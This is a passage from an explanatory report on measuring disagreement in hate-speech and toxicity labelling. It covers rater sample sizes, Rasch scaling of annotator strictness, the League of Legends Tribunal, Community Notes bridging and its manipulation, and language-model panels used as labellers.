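A model can get worse without its majority answer changing. Suppose 70% of people call a reply safe and 30% call it unsafe. Model A answers in the same proportions. Model B does too, except that 30% of its answers are replaced with coin flips, which changes its proportions to 64% and 36%. With 101 answers from each, both models almost always have a majority for "safe", so they score almost the same on accuracy even though their vote shares differ by about six points.

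With one answer from each, model A matches a randomly chosen person 58% of the time and model B 55.6%. This small difference becomes detectable over thousands of items. Adding raters can make accuracy a less sensitive test, because a stable majority hides the damage to model B.

The two datasets also differ in what "one rater per item" means. In the toxicity data, comments were rated in batches of 20, so one rating for each of 2,500 comments comes from about 125 people. In DICES, the same panel judges every conversation, so with one rater per conversation, a single person's strictness affects the whole test. This difference cannot be the full explanation, because 40 raters also gave the best result for scoring DICES by majority label when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation.

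The toxicity data may also make people look more united than they are. If 20% of people find a comment toxic, there is a 33% chance that none of five raters will say so. In that case, a simulation that resamples those five ratings treats the comment as one that everybody finds harmless, and a single rater seems sufficient. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, the results resembled those for the toxicity data, and they suggest that the small number of raters may explain the toxicity results.

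The results also depend on how the ratings are simulated. For DICES scored by majority label, *Forest vs Tree* found that 1,000 judgements were enough with one rater per conversation, while the later study needed 5,000 with 40. Both studies set distortion to 0.3 but distorted the answers differently. The *Forest vs Tree* team could not afford to collect new ratings to check its results. The simulations therefore support choosing the number of raters according to the score more strongly than they support any particular number.

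### Who is on the panel

Adding raters reduces sampling error, the error that comes from which members of a pool happen to answer, but it does not change who was recruited into the pool. Homan, Korn and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations do not account for an unrepresentative sample.

In DICES, 59% of the panel rated the conversation about the lynching tree "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues had recruited for balance between ethnic groups, so the panel does not match the American population. Reweighting the answers to roughly the American mix (60% White, 12% Black and 28% from other groups) would give 48%, just short of a majority. Recruiting another 10,000 people with the original quotas would make the 59% more precise without moving it towards 48%.

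A project studying how Black Americans experience the chatbot's reply would need the 70% among Black raters rather than either of those figures. The 70% comes from 23 people and could easily be wrong by nearly 20 points.

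## The Measuring Hate Speech corpus: a scale in place of a vote

When different people judge different comments, a comment's label depends partly on how strict its annotators are. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) estimated each annotator's strictness and adjusted the results for it. They also asked ten questions about each comment instead of one, and combined the answers into a continuous score that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

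### Ten questions about each comment

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, collected comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit between March and August 2019. Hate speech makes up perhaps 1% or less of online comments, so the team used rough classifiers to pick about 50,000 comments across the whole range of hatefulness.

Annotators rated each comment's sentiment and said whether it was about a group, such as a race, religion or gender. If it was, they answered questions about whether the comment respected, insulted or humiliated the group, attacked or defended it, called it inferior, dehumanised it, or called for violence or mass killing. Most questions had five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The tenth question asked directly whether the comment was hate speech.

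The form underlined known slurs, and annotators who moved the cursor over one saw a note that it might be a slur against a particular group. These prompts help people who would otherwise miss a coded insult, but they could also lead everyone to read a reclaimed slur as an attack.

Narrower questions did not make people agree more. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that alpha was below 0.5 for the questions as originally asked, and that it was higher for the direct question about hate speech than for the others. Agreement rose when the team merged answer options afterwards, for example by cutting the question about mass killing from five options to two. People seem to have agreed more on whether a comment called for killing than on how strongly to agree that it did.

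### Linking annotators through shared comments

The team recruited 11,143 Americans on Mechanical Turk and paid each $7 to judge 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, each given to four people. The other six came from a small reference set that the team chose to illustrate the levels of its scale, and each comment in that set received 500 to 1,200 ratings.

This design requires annotators to share comments, because an annotator who calls most comments hateful may be strict or may have received worse comments. If two annotators never judge the same comment but each shares some with a third, comparing each of them with the third puts all three on one scale. Kennedy and colleagues checked that their annotators and comments formed a single connected network, in which any two points were at most six links apart.

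### The Rasch model

The team analysed the answers with a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing, where examiners also differ in strictness. For an annotator choosing between one answer and the next more hateful one, the model is

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ.

Here pₖ is the probability of the more hateful answer and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the milder one. θ is the comment's hatefulness, α is the annotator's leniency and δ is the question's difficulty. The threshold τₖ allows some steps between answers to be harder than others. Kennedy and colleagues call α "severity", but "leniency" is clearer because a higher value makes hateful answers less likely.

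A question is difficult if only very hateful comments meet its criterion. The table uses six of the published difficulties. To keep the arithmetic simple, every question in the table has a yes-or-no answer ("Disrespectful?", "Insulting?" and so on), and the annotator's leniency is set to zero.

| Question | Difficulty | Chance of "yes", comment with θ = 1 | Chance of "yes", comment with θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
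| Disrespectful | −2.26 | 96% | 99% |
| Insulting | −0.94 | 87% | 98% |
| Dehumanising | 0.61 | 60% | 92% |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 53% | 89% |
| Calls for violence | 2.22 | 23% | 69% |
| Calls for mass killing | 3.11 | 11% | 47% |

The questions about respect and insult barely separate these two comments, because nearly everybody answers "yes" for both comments. The questions about violence and killing separate them well, but would be useless for telling a neutral comment from a mildly prejudiced one. A set of questions with different difficulties can cover the whole range, while a single yes-or-no question mainly helps separate comments near its own cut-off.

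### A strict and a lenient annotator

Suppose two annotators answer the same yes-or-no question about three comments, and the question has a difficulty of zero. The strict annotator has a leniency of −1 and the lenient one has +1. The table shows the chance that each annotator says "yes" to each comment, followed by their more likely answer.

| Comment | Hatefulness | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
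|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 27%, no | 5%, no |
| B | 0 | 73%, yes | 27%, no |
| C | 2 | 95%, yes | 73%, yes |

Both annotators rank the comments in the same order, but they will probably label B differently. Under a vote, this counts as a disagreement about B, and the label will depend on how strict a third annotator is.

The Rasch model estimates leniency from the answers alone. Across many shared comments and questions, the strict annotator's odds of saying "yes" are about 7.4 times the lenient one's, a difference of two points in leniency. The model adjusts for this difference by adding each annotator's leniency to the log-odds of a "yes". For comment B, the strict annotator's 73% is a log-odds of +1, and adding a leniency of −1 gives 0. The lenient annotator's 27% is a log-odds of −1, and adding +1 also gives 0, so both sets of answers lead to the same estimate of hatefulness.

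The adjustment matters most when annotators judge different comments. Suppose that only strict annotators see B and only lenient ones see D, a worse comment with a hatefulness of 1. About 73% of the strict annotators will call B hateful, but only 50% of the lenient ones will call D hateful. Ranking by vote share would wrongly place B above D, and the model corrects this error.

The model's adjustment for strictness corrects only for differences between annotators. If we add one point to every comment's hatefulness and every annotator's leniency, the predicted answers stay the same, so we cannot tell from the answers whether the crowd as a whole is lenient. If nearly everyone misses a coded insult, the model gives the comment a low score. Kennedy and colleagues call their score "debiased" because it corrects for individual strictness, but it can still contain errors that annotators share.

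They suggest that related methods could detect whether annotators rate comments in a particular dialect as more disrespectful than they are. Those methods look for a question whose answers don't fit with the answers to the others on some comments. But if annotators misread a friendly remark in African American English as hostile on all ten questions, no single question will stand out, and the remark will look like a hateful comment.

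### Removing annotators who do not fit

The team used a statistic called infit to find poor work. It compares how far a person's answers fall from the model's predictions with how far they should fall by chance, and its expected value is 1. The team removed people with values above 1.9, whose answers were too erratic, or below 0.37, whose answers were suspiciously regular. They also removed anyone who identified a target group in fewer than 20% of comments, since the six reference comments all concerned a group and made up 23% of each batch.

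These rules removed 24% of the annotators. Further checks, for instance on speed and location, raised the total removed to 32% and left 7,619 people. The version that researchers can download differs slightly, with 135,556 ratings of 39,565 comments by 7,912 annotators, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*.

Few of those comments still have four or more ratings. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) kept only comments with at least four, which left 5,990 comments and about 67,000 ratings. The comments they excluded, about 85% of the total, therefore have roughly two ratings each.

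Like the quality checks for DICES, infit can flag people who honestly disagree as well as careless ones. Sachdeva and colleagues explain that Rasch measurement requires data that fit the model, whereas most statistical work looks for a model that fits the data. This requirement is reasonable if the scale is right. But someone who consistently thinks polite claims of racial inferiority are worse than crude insults will give answers that look erratic if most people think the reverse. Removing such people makes the remaining data fit the model better, so the model's central assumption looks sounder than it is.

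### What the scores were checked against

The questions' estimated difficulties followed the order the team had expected, with the question about mass killing highest. Average scores for the reference comments rose from each theoretical level to the next, but hostile comments scored almost as high as dehumanising ones, and violent comments almost as high as genocidal ones. Kennedy and colleagues consider merging these levels.

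They also compared the score with the share of annotators who answered "yes" to the direct question about hate speech. The correlation was 0.60, so the vote share explained 36% of the variation in the score. They conclude that the score contains about three times as much information as the vote share. This assumes that the other 64% is all real differences in hatefulness, but some of it must be noise. The two measures also overlap, because the direct question is one of the ten that make up the score.

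The new scale correlated at 0.66 with the toxicity score from Perspective API, an outside measure, but at only 0.42 with Perspective's score for attacks on identity, even though the latter sounds closer to hate speech. Since Perspective has its own faults, the low correlation does not show which measure is wrong.

The reported reliability of the comment scores was 0.94, far higher than any agreement coefficient in the corpus. But one person's ten answers about a comment are not independent. An annotator who mistakes a joke for a threat will probably answer several questions too harshly. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model allowing for this dependence would estimate reliability more accurately.

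Most of these checks test whether the scale matches the theory behind it. They do not show whether people in the target groups would rank the comments in the same order as the scale does.

### Comments about the annotator's own group

The model gives each annotator a single leniency estimate for all comments. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested whether people judge more strictly when a comment targets their own group. They ran the model separately on 19,686 ratings of comments targeting Black people and 7,333 ratings of comments targeting White people, and compared the two leniency estimates for each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds.

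For the typical Black annotator, the odds of a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when it was White, with the comment's estimated hatefulness held constant. For the typical White annotator, the ratio was 0.97. A ratio of 1.42 would turn a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful answer into 59%. (One sentence in the paper describes both groups as more lenient towards comments about themselves, which contradicts its own figures.)

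Individuals varied widely within both groups, but much of that spread is probably noise. On average, these annotators had rated fewer than two comments targeting White people, so estimates of each annotator's leniency toward each target are very uncertain. When the researchers tested annotators one by one, most showed no significant difference between targets. Liberals were stricter than conservatives about comments targeting Black people, relative to how each group rated comments targeting White people.

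A third analysis covered eight racial groups and 55,603 ratings. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly stricter about comments targeting their own group. Latino annotators were not significantly stricter, despite a large number of ratings.

The differences are modest, but they affect the scores because over 80% of the annotators were White. Scores for comments about Black people therefore mostly reflect White annotators' judgements, and estimating a single leniency for each annotator cannot correct this. With more Black annotators, such comments would probably score a few tenths of a point higher. For comparison, the questions about dehumanisation and violence are 1.6 points apart.

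Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling any of this bias, because there is no agreed correct answer to measure it against. Even so, they recommend training majority annotators to be as sensitive as minority annotators, partly so that minority annotators do not have to label all the abuse aimed at them. This treats the target group's judgement as the standard, which is a moral choice that does not follow from the model.

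### Disputes over where hate begins

The Rasch model suits people who agree on the order of comments but disagree about where to draw the line. Some evidence suggests that many disputes are of this kind. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines 950 disputed posts in HateXplain's test set, each with three votes. On 405 of them (42.6%), every vote was for "hateful" or "offensive" and none was for "normal", so the annotators may have differed only in how bad a post must be to count as hate.

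This pattern fits the idea that some annotators are stricter than others, but doesn't prove it. The study statistically tested how often annotators dispute each type of post, but didn't test whether 42.6% is more than one would expect. Checking whether the same annotators chose "hateful" each time would be more convincing. If they did, a single number per person would explain much of the dispute.

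The disputed posts were also hard for classifiers. A classifier trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. Some drop is unavoidable, because chance partly decides a two-to-one vote. Training on the label distribution, which had helped with the Wikipedia comments, made almost no difference here.

A third classifier had a separate output for each of 106 annotators. It scored 83% on posts where annotators agreed but only 55% on posts where they disagreed. It averaged all its outputs to make a final prediction, which discards much of what it had learned about individual annotators. Its average confidence in its errors at the hateful–offensive border was 50%, compared with 71% for the classifier trained on majority labels.

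The study recommends replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. This would record more about each judgement, but a strict annotator may still give a 4 to a comment that a lenient one gives a 3. A project would need something like the Rasch model to correct for that difference.

### When people order comments differently

Adjusting for how strict each annotator is cannot reconcile annotators who disagree about which comments are worse. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very hateful), one annotator might give a higher score to a reclaimed slur between friends, while another gives a higher score to a polite claim that a group is naturally less intelligent.

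| | Reclaimed slur | Polite claim of inferiority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Second annotator | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

When everyone rates the same comments, the Rasch model estimates leniency and hatefulness from the rating totals alone. It gives the two annotators the same leniency and the two comments the same middling score, although neither annotator sees the comments that way. The scores would be the same if both annotators had rated both comments 2.

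Zhang and Çöltekin propose an Opposition Index to find items that divide people into opposing camps. It needs only the shares of annotators who gave low, middle and high ratings:

index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle).

The index is 0 if either end of the scale got no ratings and 1 if half the raters chose each end. On a scale from 0 to 2, five ratings of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2 give 2 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.8. Ratings of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 have the same range but give only 0.16, because most people chose the middle.

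One of their examples, with an index of 0.8, is a tweet that condemns men for calling their girlfriends degrading names. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some annotators marked it offensive because it repeats those names, while others responded to its message. More lenient annotators might still disagree, since some could focus on the words and others on the message.

Annotators can order items the same way and still produce a high index. Comment B in the earlier example would also get an index of 1, with one "yes" and one "no", although the two annotators agreed on the order of all three comments. The index uses the ratings of one item at a time, so it can show that opinion is split but not why. To find out, a project has to compare the same people across many items. Leniency is a good explanation if the same annotators are always on the stricter side, but not if the sides keep changing.

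Zhang and Çöltekin tested whether a model could predict disagreement from the text alone, using three datasets that included the Berkeley corpus and Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. The best correlation between predicted and actual variance in the ratings was about 0.45 for the Berkeley comments and 0.31 for the toxicity ratings. Items with a high index were the hardest to predict, and the models often underestimated how divided people were. For the Berkeley corpus, the researchers appear to have used the direct question about hate speech and treated "unclear" as a middle rating, although an annotator who can't tell whether a comment is hateful hasn't judged it moderately hateful.

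Ambiguity is a problem for the Rasch scores too, because a comment that could be a harmless joke or a vicious threat may get the same score as one that everybody finds mildly prejudiced. On a language inference task, Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three kinds of error in their measurement model, including error from the item itself, and also of an effect that depends on the match between a particular annotator and a particular item. A project can separate that effect from a momentary slip only if the same person judges the same item more than once.

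### Choosing the cut-off

A moderator deciding whether to delete a comment still needs a yes-or-no answer. The dataset card on Hugging Face suggests cutoffs, which the model did not produce: scores above 0.5 are approximately hate speech, scores below −1 are supportive speech or replies countering hate, and scores in between are neutral or ambiguous.

A user of the dataset found a comment calling white people trash labelled "no" for hate speech. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *hatespeech 3-class column*, one of the corpus's creators replied that the comment's score was 0.46, which he described as mild hate speech. By the dataset card's boundaries, that score is neutral or ambiguous.

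The researcher, platform or regulator using the scores has to decide such cases. Kennedy and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because different responses can have different thresholds. A platform might attach a warning to comments above one score and delete those above a higher one, and it could move either threshold without paying for new labels.

A cut-off can also unintentionally give different results from a majority vote. An annotator of average leniency would label a comment scoring 0.5 as hate speech only about 41% of the time, based on the simplified yes-or-no version of the model and the difficulties published in 2020. If the downloadable scores use the same scale, a platform would need a cut-off nearer 0.86 to match the majority of such annotators.

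## Users as judges: the League of Legends Tribunal and Community Notes

Researchers paid most of the annotators discussed so far, and few of the labels directly affected the people who wrote the text. Some platforms instead ask users to judge one another, and then act on those judgements. In May 2011, Riot Games, the developer of the online game League of Legends, opened the Tribunal, where players voted on whether to punish other players. In Community Notes, X (formerly Twitter) uses its users' ratings to decide which explanatory notes to show under misleading posts.

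### From reports to penalties

A League of Legends match usually has two teams of five players, often strangers. Afterwards, players can report one another for offences such as verbal abuse or deliberately helping the enemy. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) describes how the Tribunal used these reports.

A player came before the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches. Riot randomly chose up to five of the reported matches and combined them into a case. For each match, voters saw the full chat log, the result, the scoreboard, and the reasons and comments in the reports, but no names. They chose "punish" or "pardon", or skipped the case if it was too difficult. To discourage careless clicking, Riot capped the number of cases a voter could see each day and set a minimum time for each decision.

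Only players who had reached level 30 and had never been banned could vote, according to PC Gamer's *Using League of Legends' new peer review system to judge griefers*. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) reports that about 100 to 150 people voted on each case. The majority decided the verdict and Riot chose the penalty, which ranged from a week's ban to a permanent one.

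### 1.46 million verdicts

Blackburn and Kwak collected every case available in three regions in April 2013, a total of 1,460,344. Kwak and colleagues analysed the verdicts.

| Region | Cases punished | Cases pardoned | Reports of abusive language that ended in a pardon |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 80.9% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Western Europe | 86.0% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| South Korea | 85.0% | 15.0% | 17.1% |

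Voters punished about 84% of the accused overall, which is unsurprising after hundreds of reports. Kwak and colleagues suggest that Korean voters were more lenient about abusive language because they sympathised with players who berated a weak teammate, but they did not test this.

It is harder to tell how united the voters were, because Riot described each verdict only as a "majority", a "strong majority" or an "overwhelming majority", without revealing the thresholds. Neither study gives the overall share of cases at each level. In cases about helping the enemy or dying on purpose, an overwhelming majority voted for punishment 48% of the time in Korea, 27% in North America and 24% in Western Europe.

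Blackburn and Kwak trained a classifier to predict verdicts from the players' performance, the reports and the chat. Its AUC was 0.80 for telling punished players from pardoned ones. It was better at picking out overwhelming pardons (AUC 0.88) than overwhelming punishments (AUC 0.75). The most informative feature was how positive or negative the accused player's chat messages were.

The classifier's AUC of 0.80 measures agreement with the Tribunal's voters, not with Riot's staff, and is not the same as 80% accuracy. A program that always answered "punish" would match the voters' verdict in 84% of cases. The paper nevertheless compares the classifier with the Tribunal, which agreed with Riot's staff about 80% of the time, and suggests that the classifier could replace the voters with no real loss of accuracy.

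Much of the voters' 80% agreement with staff could be due to chance. Riot said its staff were less lenient than the voters, so staff presumably punished at least 84% of players. If the 80% applies to a typical mix of cases, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was at most about 0.26.

### Rewards for voting with the majority

At first, voters earned five Influence Points, an in-game currency, each time they sided with the majority. Blackburn and Kwak valued this reward at about two US cents. Riot also gave voters an accuracy score and a ranking.

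Voters learned the verdict only later, so they could not copy it. But the reward weakened the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, because it gave people a reason to guess how others would vote. Someone who clicked "punish" every time without reading anything would have received the reward in about 84% of cases.

Suppose 60% of careful voters would pardon a player. If more than one voter in six automatically clicks "punish", fewer than half of all votes will be for a pardon (at exactly one in six, the share is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5).

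Riot dropped the reward, and in *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018) it called the Tribunal "sometimes wildly inaccurate", especially while voters earned points for each "successful" penalty. This wording suggests that only votes to punish earned points, which would have been an even stronger incentive to punish. However, the launch report, MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal* (2011), describes a reward for any vote with the majority. Neither study compares verdicts before and after the change, so the size of the bias is unknown.

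The Tribunal went offline in early 2014 for what Riot called an upgrade (Kotaku, 2015) and had not returned by 2018. Riot also complained that the Tribunal was slow, whereas automated systems could issue penalties in under 15 minutes. According to PCGamesN's *League of Legends player behaviour at record bests despite missing Tribunal*, a machine-learning system was already dealing aggressively with racism, homophobia, sexism and death threats nine months after the Tribunal closed. Riot says it based its models for abusive chat partly on the Tribunal. If it trained them on the verdicts, the models may have inherited the voters' bias towards punishment.

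### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The program was not designed to judge hate speech, and a post stays online even when a note appears on it.

Under a simple vote, the larger political camp could choose all the notes. Community Notes instead uses a method called bridging, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating, where 1 is "helpful" and 0 is "not helpful", as

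predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a constant, iᵤ is the rater's generosity and iₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's position (fᵤ) by the note's position (fₙ) on an axis of disagreement. The program estimates all these values from the ratings alone, without labels for what the axis means or which side anyone is on.

The estimation penalises large values, five times as strongly for the first three terms as for the positions. The model therefore explains a good rating, as far as possible, by the rater and the note being on the same side. Publication depends only on a note's general helpfulness, which must reach 0.40.

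The following example has eight raters at +1 on the axis and two at −1. The constant is 0.2, every rater's generosity is zero, and "somewhat helpful" counts as 0.5. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the penalties.

| Note | Ratings from the eight | Ratings from the two | Average rating | Note's position | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by one side | All 1 | All 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
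| Moderately liked by both | Four 1, four 0.5 | One 1, one 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |

For the first note, the model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 from the smaller one. The note's general helpfulness is too low for publication, although 80% of raters called it helpful and its average rating is higher than the second note's. The second note passes easily. When the two sides have positions of +1 and −1, a note's general helpfulness depends on the midpoint between their average ratings, however many raters each side has.

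Like the Rasch model, this model allows for some raters being more generous than others. Its last term also allows two raters to rank the same notes differently, which the Rasch model cannot do.

Wojcik and colleagues tested several methods of choosing notes in a survey in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by an 84% supermajority, the reduction was 22%. The team used this survey to select its algorithm, so the winning method's result may have been partly luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, though that survey also included notes slightly below the standard for publication.

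### Pressure to conform

Community Notes also scores its raters by how often they agree with the outcome. The version that Wojcik and colleagues describe ignored people whose ratings matched notes' provisional labels less than 66% of the time. This check used only ratings made before the label appeared, so raters could not copy the label, though they could still try to guess it. From September 2022, new contributors also had to build a record of agreeing with outcomes before they could write notes.

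*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared raters' behaviour before and after that change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their predicted agreement with each note fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters on the smaller side also shifted away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

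One would expect this if people were hiding unpopular opinions, but the study had no comparison group unaffected by the new rule. The definition of a helpful note became looser at about the same time. The model's error in predicting the following week's ratings also rose by 76%, so the lower correlation could partly reflect a poorer fit.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their position on the axis, so that people who consistently disagree with the majority keep their influence. This weighting reduced the average prediction error by 5.7%, but accounts that vote mechanically for one side would be highly predictable and so would also gain weight. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes weighting raters by quality, partly to resist manipulation.

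### Whether bridging could recognise abuse

Suppose a platform uses the same method to decide whether posts are attacks, with ratings of 1 for "attack" and 0 for "harmless". The target group makes up 10% of raters. The constant is still 0.2, and a post counts as an attack if its score reaches 0.40.

The result depends on which disagreement the axis captures. In the table, the axis separates either the target group from everyone else or two political camps, with the target group split evenly between them.

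| Post | Share of raters who say "attack" | Score if the axis separates the target group | Score if the axis is political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded insult that only the target group recognises | 10% | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Coded insult that 20% of outsiders also recognise | 28% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Friendly use of a slur that only outsiders call an attack | 90% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the axis separates the target group from outsiders, bridging does better than a majority vote. It still misses an insult that no outsider recognises, but it needs only 20% of outsiders to agree with the group, whereas a majority vote needs more than 44%. It also doesn't flag the friendly slur, which a majority vote would treat as an attack.

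These advantages disappear with a political axis. The coded insult scores −0.10, low enough for the 2022 version of Community Notes to label a note "not helpful" instead of leaving it undecided. The friendly slur counts as an attack, as it would under a majority vote.

The second situation seems more likely on a general platform, because the estimation picks the axis that best explains all the ratings, and a small group's disagreement over a few posts explains little of the total. Meta's version of Community Notes uses X's algorithm. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns that reducing a society's divisions to one axis can marginalise minorities. A technical expert told the Board that the axis might even reflect whether contributors like a particular football star.

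Chance and colleagues found low agreement on reclaimed slurs, which suggests that the target group may also be too divided to form a side. A platform could give the target group's ratings extra weight directly, but it would need to know who belonged to the group.

### Evidence from toxic and hateful posts

No published study appears to have tested bridging on users' judgements of hate speech. In the nearest study, *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated simpler forms of voting with data from the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, whose participants had also said whether each comment should be removed. Chen and Lee drew teams of moderators with different demographic mixes, removed comments according to the moderators' answers, and measured how much this reduced the toxicity perceived by each demographic group.

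Groups were generally better protected when more of the moderators shared their identity. When one moderator decided each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users were less protected than others until LGB people made up about 40% of the pool. When a majority of five moderators decided, the threshold was about 70%. Black users were less protected than White users until about 60% of the pool was Black. A pool that matched the American population therefore gave both groups less protection.

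These thresholds are uncertain. Each comment had only about five real ratings, so Chen and Lee had to estimate most of the votes for the majority rule. A moderator's own rating may also be one of the few used to measure how toxic their group finds a comment. Unless the simulation excludes such ratings, some of the benefit to the moderator's group is automatic. "Protection" here means less content that a group finds toxic, whether or not the content is about that group.

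*A Home for Hate* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Jewish Council for Public Affairs, examined antisemitic posts on X, taking the 100 most-viewed from each of three categories of conspiracy theory. Only four of the 300 had a visible Community Note, and the other 296 drew 86 million views, according to The Algemeiner's *X Acted on Just 12% of Top Antisemitic Conspiracy Posts, Study Finds* (2025). Elon Musk, X's owner, has argued that it is better to have hateful views in the open, where people can rebut them, as CNN's *Musk's X is go-to platform for antisemitism, study finds* reports.

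That count doesn't show whether raters rejected notes or nobody wrote any. Holocaust denial also suits Community Notes unusually well because it is a false factual claim, whereas a slur or a threat often contains no claim to correct.

Notes are also slow. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it, and anyone it attacks may have been among the first.

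Ordinary reports from the target group often have little effect either. The Algemeiner's *Social Media Fails to Curb Rising Antisemitism* (2026) describes a World Jewish Congress study of 754 antisemitic posts that Jewish communities reported to social media companies between February 2025 and April 2026. In May, 613 were still online. The platforms, not other users, decided these cases, and some posts may not have broken the platforms' rules.

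### Coordinated reporting

When reports or votes have consequences, people have a reason to coordinate them. This is probably the most serious weakness of user judging, because a campaign can produce hundreds of matching judgements that all come from one decision.

*Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites a case on the Chinese platform Weibo in which celebrities' fans publicly coordinated to report posts that criticised their idols. Blackburn and Kwak mention a similar problem in Dota 2, another online game, which automatically muted players who received enough reports. Players complained that others used the reports to harass innocent people.

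A small campaign can have a large effect because few ordinary users report anything. Kwak and colleagues found a median of one report per match, even among matches that reached the Tribunal. Players also report much more when asked. When someone had written "report" in the chat visible to both teams, the odds that opponents reported a player for helping them were 16 times as high. Players probably ask for reports when the behaviour is blatant, so the request itself may not explain the whole difference.

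*The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) is more reassuring. It concludes that users of Yahoo Answers, a site where people answered one another's questions, generally did not exploit the reporting system. The number of reports a user made correlated highly with the number that proved valid. But this would be true even if half of everyone's reports were false, because people who report more would also have more valid reports. Even if most users reported honestly, some could still have run occasional campaigns against particular people.

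A second stage of review can stop some false reports. In the Tribunal, even hundreds of reports only opened a case, and other players then read the chat. This works if the members of a false-reporting campaign can't also dominate the vote.

Bridging gives further protection because a campaign from one side moves a note along the axis more than it raises the note's general helpfulness. But *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that coordinated groups can fake agreement across the divide in the core model, so X adds other defences.

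Dishonest raters may find it easier to block agreement on a note than to fake it. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, no helpful notes appeared. The filter for unreliable raters failed at about the same point, because the dishonest raters had shifted the consensus it used to identify them. The simulations depend on assumptions about how people rate, and the algorithm suppressed over 40% of helpful notes in most conditions even when every rater was honest.

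If a platform used bridging to identify abuse, harassers could protect their own posts by voting "harmless" to keep the score below the threshold, without having to persuade anyone on the other side.

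## Panels of language models in place of people

Large language models are cheap enough to replace human voters altogether. A researcher gives several models the same comment and instructions, then treats the majority answer as the crowd's verdict. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers at about a thirtieth of the cost. Other studies that year were more critical, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

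### Six models and 34 people

Wang and colleagues collected almost 98,000 posts from X that contained the words "election" and "2024". Six models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta, marked whether each post contained conspiracy claims, speculation, sensationalism, hate speech or satire. Using the same definitions, 34 Mechanical Turk workers labelled 1,000 of the posts, chosen at random, with three workers per post. Labelling those 1,000 posts cost between $0.05 and $9 per model, compared with an estimated $130 for one worker.

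The researchers treated the majority label from the three workers as correct and compared it with the majority label from three models. The table covers four of the five categories, and its figures are averages over many combinations of models. Recall is the share of posts flagged by the workers' majority that the models' majority also flagged.

| Category | Kappa, two workers | Kappa, two models | Kappa, models' majority and workers' majority | Recall |
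|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 85% |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 49% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that model majorities match human ones well on clearly defined categories and less well on subjective ones such as satire. The results for conspiracy and satire fit this conclusion, but those for speculation do not. Recall for speculation is high largely because the models applied that label to 33% to 59% of posts. Kappa, which also takes false alarms into account, is only 0.31.

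The hate speech result also needs some care because the definition included false statements that damage a person's reputation, so an ordinary lie about a politician could count as hate speech. Using five models instead of three did not improve agreement with the workers.

### When the benchmark is in doubt

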